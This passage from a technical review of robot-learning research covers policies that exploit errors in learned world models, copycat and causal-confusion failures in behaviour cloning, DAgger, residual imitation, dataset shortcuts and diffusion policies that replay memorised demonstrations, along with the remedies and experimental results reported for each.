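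Jiang and colleagues also recorded the policy's success rate inside the world model during training. Before the update, this rate could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting prediction errors. The two rates moved closer together after the update. On two of the four groups of tasks, the original policy scored 50.0% and the full method averaged 82.5%. The average was 79.7% when every imagined attempt started from the beginning, and 77.5% when the extra 1,000 attempts came from the original policy, so the benefit of the update did not come only from having more data. The two safeguards therefore account for only a small part of the improvement over the original policy.

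Another approach is to keep the unreliable predictions but pay less for them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to look at eight predicted frames, the actions that led to them and two reference images, and to output a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.3$, their usual setting, a predicted success with a score of 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1. Even a success with the maximum score of 1 still earns 0.7, and a failure earns nothing, so a policy can still gain by exploiting the world model. With $\alpha = 1$, the same success would earn nothing.

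The score works fairly well. People labelled 50 predicted clips from LIBERO and judged 18 to be hallucinated. The network scored a random hallucinated clip higher than a random sound one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. The false predictions tended to look better than the sound ones, so an engineer can't spot them by looking for blurred or distorted images.

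HaWMPO raised average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks from 48.7% to 63.7%. For comparison, Chen and colleagues reran WoVR without updating the world model, and it reached 60.9%. The table shows their results (in per cent) beside those that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Task group | WoVR, full | WoVR without update, original | WoVR without update, rerun | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.2 | 75.4 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
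| Object | 80.8 | 76.2 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 77.4 | – | 64.0 | 61.6 |

The starting policies were almost equally good in the two papers, but WoVR without the update scored 76.2% on the Object tasks in one and 49.6% in the other. Both runs lacked the update, so its absence cannot explain the gap. Other details of training, such as its length, evidently affect the score by more than the 2.8 points by which HaWMPO beat the rerun on average. On the Goal tasks, training with the penalty scored slightly lower than training without it, although setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the score to 66.2%. On a real G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. These differences are too small to establish which method is better.

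### Exploitation that did little harm

A policy that exploits its world model may still improve on the real robot. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm gather 30 hours of data largely on its own. A vision-language model proposed tasks, and a vision-language-action model attempted them, often failing in varied ways. Human demonstrations contained few failures, and the most common error of world models trained on them was to predict success where the real attempt failed.

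The researchers then used each kind of world model to fine-tune policies that had learned from ten demonstrations or fewer. Fine-tuning in the model trained on play raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. The model trained on demonstrations brought smaller gains, and training in it became unstable. The policy exploited failures that the model had not detected, and success on the real robot fell.

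In several runs with the weaker world models, however, the policy partly collapsed into movements that made no sense in reality but earned a high reward in the model. Even so, it often worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a policy learns useful behaviour from the correct predictions, while the exploits it also learns do no damage because they apply to imagined situations that the real robot never encounters. They add that this holds only if the false predictions do not dominate the updates that affect behaviour on real trajectories.

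Their training method probably helped to meet that condition. It left the original policy unchanged and trained only a small network to choose the random noise from which that policy generates its actions. The robot was therefore limited to movements that the original policy could produce. The G1 policy learned from scratch, so it had no such limit. Yin and colleagues also found that random variation in the world model's predictions made policies more robust, apparently because it exposed them to several plausible outcomes, much as randomised physics does.

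A world model can evaluate policies accurately and still be unsafe for training them. Yin and colleagues compared predicted and real success rates for 18 policies and found a correlation of 0.88 for the model trained on play. Those policies had learned from demonstrations, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the model's errors. When policies were fine-tuned inside a world model for too long, they repeatedly returned to a few imagined states with high rewards, and their real success rate fell while their imagined one appeared to rise. Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the policy close to the original, or testing it on the real robot during training and stopping when it no longer improves there.

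## Imitation policies that follow the wrong cue

A policy trained by behaviour cloning can learn to predict the demonstrator's actions from a cue that the demonstrator did not use, and it then fails when that cue no longer predicts the right action. This can happen even though behaviour cloning needs no reward and, with demonstrations from a real robot, no simulator whose faulty physics the policy could exploit.

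Suppose a driver records 1,000 time steps, half of them braking and half driving, and switches between the two 50 times. A policy that ignores the road and copies the previous action predicts 95% of the steps correctly, but gets every start and stop wrong. A policy that responds to the traffic lights but misreads them in 6% of the steps scores only 94%, so training favours the copying policy. Testing on new recordings of the same driver would give the same ranking. When the copying policy drives the car, however, the previous action is its own, so a car that begins at rest keeps braking and a moving car never stops.

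Real datasets are similar, if less extreme. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 100 hours of driving in the simulator CARLA, steering and acceleration hardly changed from one step to the next in 68.8% of cases and changed substantially in only 9%.

### When more information makes driving worse

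De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly, but the car does not brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only once the brakes are applied. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to detect the pedestrian instead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

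They tested this by adding the previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (a simple control problem), the one-legged hopper and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. However, policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when it played.

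De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V from overhead images. One network also received the car's past positions.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

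The collision counts vary too much between runs to be strong evidence on their own, but the network with the better predictions covered barely half the distance.

The remedy is to find out by experiment which observations matter. If an observation consists of $n$ variables, each of them either influences the expert or does not, which gives $2^n$ possibilities. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover them all:

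$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\left([X \odot G,\ G]\right).$$

$X$ is the observation and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some variables and blanks out the rest. During training, $G$ changes at random, so the network learns to act on any subset. The robot then tries different subsets, and the algorithm keeps the one that earns the most reward. Thirty variables would give about a billion subsets, so the algorithm assumes that each variable adds a fixed amount to the reward or subtracts one from it, and estimates these amounts by linear regression. Alternatively, an expert labels the states in which the network's actions vary most between subsets.

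On MountainCar and the hopper, a few dozen trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes. In the Atari games, after another network had compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, the method also recovered most of the lost performance, though expert labels did not work. The method needs variables that separate causes from nuisances. When the experimenters rotated MountainCar's three variables so that each became a mixture, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

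Trial episodes require a reward, which behaviour cloning had avoided, but here the reward only helps to choose a subset of variables, not to train the policy's movements. De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only on nuisance variables they had added themselves, which are easier to find than an unknown one in a camera image.

### Copying the previous action

A policy can often infer the previous action from its observations, even when that action is not an input. For example, two successive camera frames show how a car has just moved, and so what its driver has just done. The policy may then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when consecutive expert actions are strongly correlated and the observations reveal the past ones. This copying is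 more limited than replaying a whole demonstration, since the policy repeats only its latest action.

One study trained policies in six MuJoCo tasks on two successive observations, which included joint positions but not velocities. It then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than those of the expert it had learned from. For the hopper, the prediction error was one-eighth of the expert's. One walker fell because its right knee kept repeating its last movement and never bent, and some cheetahs never started to move.

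To remove the shortcut, Wen and colleagues train three networks against each other:

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_E\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\left(D(\mu_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\right).$$

The encoder $E$ condenses the recent observations into a summary $e_t$, which is a noisy version of $\mu_t$, and $F$ predicts the expert's action $a_t$ from $e_t$. $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. The middle term penalises the encoder for passing on unnecessary information. The adversary $D$ is trained to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$, and the encoder's loss is lower when $D$ fails.

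The adversary also receives the current action as input. This is crucial because the previous and current actions are usually almost the same, so an encoder that erased everything about the previous action would erase most of the information needed to predict the current one. When the adversary already has the current action, the information the two actions share doesn't improve its predictions, so training doesn't push the encoder to erase that information.

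The table gives average rewards. DAgger, which the next part explains, asks an expert for extra labels during training.

| Task | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | With adversary | DAgger, 100 labels | DAgger, 1,000 labels | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,090 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 978 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 688* | 812* | 4,963 |
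| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 701 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,080 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

(*For the humanoid, DAgger used 100,000 and 500,000 labels.)

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks even without the adversary, because it contains the missing velocities. The adversary let the policy use that information with less copying. On the hopper, a version without the middle term predicted held-out expert actions with ten times the error of ordinary cloning but scored 683 against cloning's 293, so choosing between the two by prediction error would select the worse policy.

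The method did not transfer to camera images, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Chuang and colleagues tested it in CARLA on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. In dense traffic it completed 31 of the 100 drives on average, compared with 34 for ordinary cloning from seven frames. Many of the cars driven by cloned policies stopped for an obstacle and never started moving again.

Their own remedy trains one network to predict the change in the action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$, from the image history. A second network sees the latest image and an internal summary from the first, but no earlier images. Copying the last action does not help predict a change, so training does little to encode that action in the summary. This version completed 52 drives. To check for copying, they took scenes in which a moving car should keep going and replaced all the past frames with the current one, which made the car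 appear stationary. The ordinary policy then stopped in 41% of cases and theirs in 16%, so their method weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested a driving planner for copying by giving it the same second of past movement as in the original recording but changing the destination, so that it had to, for example, turn instead of driving straight on. The share of completed drives fell from 51% to 21%. This drop overstates the copying, because the planner's inputs were past movements and a map, and did not include the new destination. When Zhou and colleagues chose whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the goal, it completed 31%. A version with added reinforcement learning, which did receive the goal, completed 50% but collided or left the road in about half of the drives.

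### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Copying is possible partly because the demonstrations contain so few of the situations in which it fails. An expert does not sit at a green light, so the recordings do not include what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, fill this gap with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

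1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

Of the 1,000 recorded steps in the example, about 500 follow a braking step, and the driver keeps braking in 475 of those. If the copying policy then waits at a green light for 475 steps and the expert labels each of them "drive", copying is right in only 475 of the 975 steps that follow braking, or 49%, so the policy has to use the light.

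Ross and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the method. Let a cloned policy err with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, over a task of $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each step. Its total cost $J(\pi)$ can then exceed the expert's cost $J(\pi^*)$ by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar and spoil all the remaining steps. For DAgger, with enough rounds, the bound is

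$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

$\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve over the states visited in all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $T = 100$ and an error rate of 0.001, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 10 and $T\varepsilon$ is 0.1. This improvement depends on mistakes being recoverable. If a robot drops a glass, even an expert cannot undo the damage, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the improvement disappears.

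In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a policy cloned from a human expert kept falling off the track even when trained on more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the policy learned to get Mario free and covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average stage length of 4,200 to 4,300.

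DAgger needs the expert to stay available throughout training. The 20 rounds on Mario took 100,000 labels from a planning program with access to the game's internal state. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopper to match their method. Chuang and colleagues gave it 150,000 labels in CARLA, and it completed 43 drives in dense traffic, fewer than their own method completed without them. Labelling can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because it can put a human driver into the near-collisions that a half-trained policy produces.

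### A correction that cancels the original policy

It takes less of an expert's time to have a person take over only when a robot is about to fail. In residual imitation, engineers leave a large trained policy unchanged and use these takeovers to train a small network, the residual head, to add a correction to each action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that an obvious way of building the head defeats its purpose.

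Let $a_b$ be the action that the original policy proposes and $a_h$ the action that the human takes instead. The head should output the difference, $a_h - a_b$. If it receives $a_b$ as an input, its error is

$$\Delta(a_b,\cdot) - (a_h - a_b) = \left[a_b + \Delta(a_b,\cdot)\right] - a_h.$$

The left side is the error of a correction $\Delta$, where the dot stands for the camera images and the robot's state. The right side is the error of a policy that clones the human's whole action from the same inputs. The two training problems therefore have the same solutions. The head can copy $-a_b$ from its input, which cancels the original policy, but it has to learn everything else itself.

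Suppose a gripper moves along a line, and a person twice takes over to bring it to a socket at 12 cm, once when the original policy proposed 10 cm and once when it proposed 7 cm. The right corrections are +2 and +5 cm, and the rule $12 - a_b$, where $a_b$ is the original policy's proposal, fits both. If the socket is later at 30 cm and the original policy proposes 29 cm, this rule subtracts 17 cm and sends the gripper back to 12 cm.

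A policy that relies on the brake light gets the start of braking wrong, because the light is off until the driver brakes. Recordings with more of these moments would therefore increase the training error caused by that shortcut. The residual head's label includes $-a_b$ by definition, so no amount of data can remove that term. More takeovers could still teach the head to clone the human better, but a small network would then be learning the entire task in exactly the situations where a much larger one had failed.

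Guo and colleagues address this by withholding $a_b$ from the head and giving it only the length of the proposed step. The original policy computes $a_b$ from the images, the robot's state and the instruction, so a powerful enough head could perhaps reconstruct much of it. Withholding $a_b$ therefore makes the shortcut much harder to learn but doesn't rule it out.

In a simulated task, a robot had to place a soft thermal pad on a target. The original policy, the vision-language-action model π0.5, succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. The corrected version reached 95%, but when the head also received $a_b$, success fell to 40%, below the original policy's rate. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, moving slightly back and forth until time ran out.

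They also tested the method on a real arm that had to push three kinds of plug into a power strip. Two hours of human takeovers raised success from 3 to 16 of 30 attempts. Retraining the whole policy on two hours of takeovers, as a variant of DAgger does, gave 6 successes. They never ran the real arm with $a_b$ as an input to the head, so the evidence for that choice comes from simulation.

### Camera views that reveal the task

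Combining datasets can also introduce a misleading cue. Engineers train general-purpose policies on recordings merged from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. If one laboratory recorded only tasks with cans and another only tasks with spoons, a policy can recognise the laboratory from the image and ignore the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, using Open X-Embodiment, a merged collection of over a million recordings. In a simulator that imitates two of the source laboratories, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in the other laboratory's data.

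To measure how varied a sub-dataset $D_i$ is, they turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers with pretrained vision networks and compute

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two randomly chosen images. If all images are identical, the diversity is 1, and it rises as they move apart. The constant $t$ determines how close two images must be to count as similar. With $t = 20$, a pair at a squared distance of 0.1 contributes 0.14, and a pair at 0.5 contributes almost nothing. Disparity is the same measure for pairs of images from different sub-datasets:

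$$S_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,y\sim D_j}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]},$$

where $m$ is the number of sub-datasets. Disparity divided by diversity measures fragmentation, which is high when each sub-dataset forms a tight cluster far from the others.

Xing and colleagues found that the 27 sub-datasets they examined were far less diverse than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, which was designed to be varied, fell short by several orders of magnitude. Most sub-datasets had fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 task descriptions appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The descriptions were still fairly similar in meaning, while the images differed a great deal. Xing and colleagues argue that networks learn first from whatever varies most, which would explain why these policies follow the images rather than the descriptions.

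How strongly the view reveals the task can be expressed as normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or views in common, it equals

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}} + 4},$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and views within each sub-dataset. With one task and one view in each, $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. With four equally common tasks and four views in each, it is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3. The view still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, but this no longer settles which of the four tasks to do.

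Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on $\bar I$ for overlapping sub-datasets, which is zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and views. Their proof works only if the shared tasks and views are equally common in both. Suppose two sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and two views, but 99% of the recordings in one use task A and 99% use view A, while the other has the same proportions for task B and view B. The limit is 0, yet $\bar I$ is about 0.86. A few recordings of the missing combinations are therefore not enough to make the view uninformative about the task.

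In a simulated experiment, three policies learned to put a bowl on a plate from data that used one range of camera angles for some bowl positions and another range for the rest. The policies were then tested with the angles swapped. Policies that had relied entirely on the camera angle began to succeed some of the time when each half of the training data was more varied or the two camera ranges were closer together, although more bowl positions did not help a policy with no language input. However, raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, with a separate angle for each task, reduced one policy's success to zero because each angle then identified a single task.

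In the real-robot experiment, they fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then tested each instruction with the camera that had filmed the other bag's demonstrations. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it followed the instruction.

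| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object linked the two halves of the data. If it was as common in each half as the bag, $\bar I$ fell only from 1 to 0.4, so the view still carried information about the task, but the policy no longer relied on it. The demonstrations with this object also gave the policy more data, which may explain part of the rise in success. The artificial views required no new recordings because a network redrew each image as the other camera would have seen it. In a separate experiment, the researchers digitally swapped objects between scenes, which lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1 to 0.68 in simulation. Xing and colleagues have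 not tried any of these repairs on the full collection and do not know which cues policies trained on it use.

A single dataset can have the same fault if each scene goes with just one instruction. *APT* (2026) gives a bound on how little a policy then gains from reading. If the uncertainty about the instruction, once the policy has seen the picture, is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$0 \le L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \le \epsilon,$$

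where $L_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest possible loss with the instruction and $L_{\text{without}}$ the lowest without it. If nine scenes in ten allow only one task and the tenth allows two equally likely ones, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 bits. *LangForce* (2026) measured the effect on 24 simulated household tasks. A policy that never saw an instruction succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, and one that did succeeded in 47.8%.

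The reverse also happens. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that use the instruction to recall a familiar movement or location from the demonstrations, and use the camera only to adjust it. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, report that a familiar noun can trigger the action that went with it in training even when the verb has changed, and that a robot may lift its gripper even after closing it on nothing. More demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing these habits. Liu and colleagues instead alter the wrist camera's view, add detail to the instructions and include failed attempts labelled with what the robot actually did. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes a different training method, "task scrubbing", for policies that rely on visual cues in place of the instruction. Changing the instruction while keeping the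 scene the same exposes such policies, whereas an ordinary success rate does not.

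## A diffusion policy that replays its demonstrations

Some policies go further than copycat policies and store whole movements, using the camera mainly to choose which one to replay. He et al. argue that diffusion policies, a popular kind of imitation policy, do this when they learn from few demonstrations, and that doing so improves their performance.

### From random noise to a movement

A diffusion policy produces a short sequence of actions in much the same way as an image generator produces a picture. During training, a computer adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time:

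$$x^{k-1} = \alpha\left(x^k - \beta\,\varepsilon_\theta(x^k, o, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $x^k$ is the action sequence with $k$ denoising steps still to go, $o$ is the observation and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule, and the last term adds a little fresh noise. The robot acts on the final sequence, $x^0$. In the original design this sequence has 16 actions, and the robot carries out 8 of them before it takes new images and starts again, according to *diffusion policy* (2024), a set of University of Washington lecture slides.

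The training loss favours copying. To see why, leave out the images and suppose the demonstrations contain the sequences $a_1, \ldots, a_n$. If $x$ is one of these plus noise of size $\sigma$, the guess at the original with the lowest average squared error is

$$\hat a(x) = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-a_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-a_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

Suppose one stored reach ends at 0 cm and another at 10 cm, and the noisy sample ends at 4 cm. When $\sigma$ is 10 cm, the two weights are nearly equal and the best guess is 4.75 cm. When $\sigma$ is 1 cm, the nearer reach has over 99.99% of the weight and the best guess is practically 0 cm. The noise shrinks towards zero as the steps proceed, so a network with the lowest possible loss would generate only stored sequences. (*Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026)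 does without a trained network altogether.)

Copying is even simpler with images, because a lookup table has the lowest possible loss if no image occurs twice. The policy's response to an image between two stored ones depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### A star drawn from too few points

Real networks don't always reach the lowest possible loss. He et al. illustrated this by training small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star.

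| Size of network | Trained on 3,000 points | Trained on 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 parameters | Erratic points | Roughly a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | Copies of the training points | The whole star |

Diffusion policies have 100 million parameters and train on at most a few hundred demonstrations, so they resemble the large network trained on few points. The comparison is loose because each demonstration supplies many images, although successive images are nearly identical. On other shapes, such as an ellipse, the large network sometimes copied its training points only where the gaps between them were wide, and filled in the shape where they were close together.

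### Thirty cups and an empty square

For the main experiment, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to make a real arm grasp a cup. They recorded one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, spaced evenly over the workspace except for a square in the middle that they left empty. One camera was fixed and another sat on the robot's wrist. They then tried four kinds of change:

- They placed the cup midway between trained positions.
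- They moved it slowly from one trained position, across the empty square, to another.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They added objects, changed the lighting, or replaced the camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

The policy almost exactly reproduced a training movement every time, according to He and colleagues. When the cup stood between four trained positions, the arm followed the recorded path to one of the four. A policy that worked out the reach from the cup's position should have produced an in-between movement, and its movements should have become worse as the cup left the trained area. Given a picture of a cat, the policy still made a movement from the demonstrations, and with unfamiliar images it tended to fall back on the same one or two.

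The cat and dog pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view. The cup stayed at a trained position, so the wrist camera could still have helped the policy choose which recording to replay. In five of seven altered scenes, the policy replayed the recording for the cup's true position.

He and colleagues do not claim that the replayed movements were useful. They report success rates only for the trained positions, where the policy always grasped the cup, so it is unknown how often it grasped a cup placed between those positions.

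### Measuring replay

To measure how closely a movement resembles a recording, they define a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{output},\ \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\ \text{second nearest})}.$$

The distance $d$ is the average gap between matching points on two paths, and "nearest" and "second nearest" are the two training paths closest to the output. An exact replay makes the numerator 0, so it scores 1. If two recorded reaches are 10 cm apart and the policy follows a path halfway between them, the score is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The policy's score stayed close to 1 when there were distractors in the scene.

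A policy that worked out its reach from scratch would also end up close to the demonstration at a trained position, so a high score there is no evidence of memorisation. The score also depends on how far apart the recordings are, and sparse demonstrations make small adjustments look like replay. A policy that shifts its path by 1 cm to suit a new cup position scores 0.9 if the recordings are 10 cm apart, but only 0.5 if they are 2 cm apart.

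He and colleagues also tested two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. The average score was 0.88 for moving a can, where the paths deviated from the nearest recording by 2.0 mm, and 0.82 for placing a square ring on a peg, where they deviated by 4.4 mm. Together, these figures suggest that neighbouring recordings were only about 2 cm apart. The policy clearly stayed near its demonstrations, but a few millimetres can determine whether a ring fits over a peg, and the score does not show whether such deviations were errors or corrections.

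### An explicit lookup table

If a diffusion policy is in effect a lookup table, an actual lookup table should control the robot equally well. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A network turns each recorded moment (the two camera images and, optionally, the gripper's pose) into a short list of numbers called a code. The table stores each code and its place in the demonstration. When the robot runs, ALT encodes the current images, finds the most similar stored code and executes the recorded actions from that point on.

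The network learns its codes by recognising altered copies of the same moment. For a copy $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/0.4}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}/0.4}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two codes and $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is low when partners have similar codes and copies of different moments do not. Actions do not appear in it, so the network learns to recognise situations and never learns how to reach for a cup.

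| Method | Success at trained positions | Time per decision | Right recording in seven altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-by-pixel comparison | 63.3% | 0.09 s | 6 |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s | 5 |
| ALT | 100% | 0.009 s | 5, with an alarm in the other 2 |

ALT matched the diffusion policy at the trained positions, chose actions almost 300 times faster and took up 45.5 MB instead of 5.3 GB. Since a program that can only replay passes the test at these positions perfectly, the test is a poor check on whether a robot can work out a grasp. The result does not prove that the diffusion policy works the same way internally. The faults in the specification are in the data and the test, because neither includes a cup at any other position.

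The table's performance depends on its codes. Comparing raw pixels found the right recording for every trained position but often failed once the arm was moving. An online summary of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the version He and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, reports that success fell to 13–16% when they used a vision transformer, a different type of image network.

Unlike an ordinary diffusion policy, ALT can also raise an alarm. If the best match falls below a chosen similarity threshold, the robot treats the scene as out-of-distribution and switches to a safe fallback. With the threshold at 0.9 and no pose input, the alarm went off in all seven altered scenes. At 0.75 it went off in two, and ALT chose the right recording in the other five, where the stricter setting would have stopped the robot unnecessarily. The cup stood at a trained position in all seven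 scenes, so the test does not show whether the alarm responds to a cup that has moved a few centimetres. Such a shift changes the image little but can make the recorded grasp miss.

### Why replay can help

He and colleagues favour memorisation when data are scarce for two reasons. A recalled movement has worked before, and the policy observes the scene again after each short sequence of actions, unlike the oscillators that walk without sensors. If the arm drifts or somebody moves the cup, the policy can select a different recording. Their project page shows ALT changing course as soon as the cup moves, while the diffusion policy lags because each decision takes so long.

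However, selecting again cannot take the gripper to a destination that no recording contains. If the trained positions form a grid with 10 cm between neighbours, a cup in the middle of a grid square is about 7 cm from the nearest trained position. The gripper may be wide enough to make up for some of that distance. Otherwise, halving the largest miss takes about four times as many demonstrations, or more if the cup's orientation matters.

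They also argue that overfitting is necessary for good performance. They held out a third of the demonstrations and stopped training when the loss on those was lowest, at around training step 650. The resulting policy could not accurately reproduce even the movements it had trained on. But held-out loss is a poor guide here, as it was for the copycat policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) studied flow policies, which, like diffusion policies, turn noise into actions step by step. With one type of network, taking three steps instead of one raised success on a precise assembly task from 6% to 72%, while the held-out loss barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.092. A rising loss is therefore weak evidence that a policy has stopped generalising.

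### Precise tasks and other policies

Pan and colleagues tested the lookup-table idea on that assembly task, Tool-Hang. Their table blended the actions recorded for the five states most similar to the current one. It succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with 78% for flow policies and 58% for networks that predict actions directly. They conclude that a lookup table may explain success on simple tasks, such as moving the can, but not on tasks that need precision and contact.

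Their table was cruder than ALT. It compared states without a learned encoding, and it blended five actions instead of replaying one. A better index might have performed much better, as it did with the cups. Still, the result is evidence against extending the claim to all diffusion policies. It also casts some doubt on the value of looking up actions more often. The table reached 12% when it committed to 16 actions at a time, 4% with 8 actions, and 0% when it chose again at every step, perhaps because it kept switching between recordings.

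Pan and colleagues propose a different account, in which the policy stays close to what the demonstrators did without copying any one of them. They pushed the robot slightly off its recorded paths and measured how far each predicted action $a$ lay from every possible combination of the recorded actions nearby:

$$\min_c \lVert a - Ac\rVert.$$

The columns of $A$ are the neighbouring actions and $c$ holds their weights. If one neighbour moves left and another moves forward, a diagonal movement has a distance of zero although it copies neither. Flow policies stayed closer to these weighted combinations of neighbouring actions than direct prediction did. That fits the observation that diffusion policies make familiar-looking movements in unfamiliar scenes, but a policy could still mix neighbouring actions in new ways. Pan and colleagues say they cannot explain why the effect occurs.

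A shortage of demonstrations does not by itself force a policy to replay them. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* compares three policies trained on the same data: the diffusion policy, ACT (another imitation method that outputs short action sequences) and GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training. It concludes that the diffusion policy memorises, that ACT interpolates but copes badly with unfamiliar scenes, and that GR00T interpolates and copes well. The online summary gives these similarity scores:

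| Test | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained positions | 0.935 | 0.465 | 0.783 |
| Distractors | 0.837 | 0.278 | 0.798 |
| Cup moved across the empty square | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.725 |
| Cup moved out to the side | 0.838 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
| Cup moved out to the back | 0.875 | 0.355 | 0.745 |

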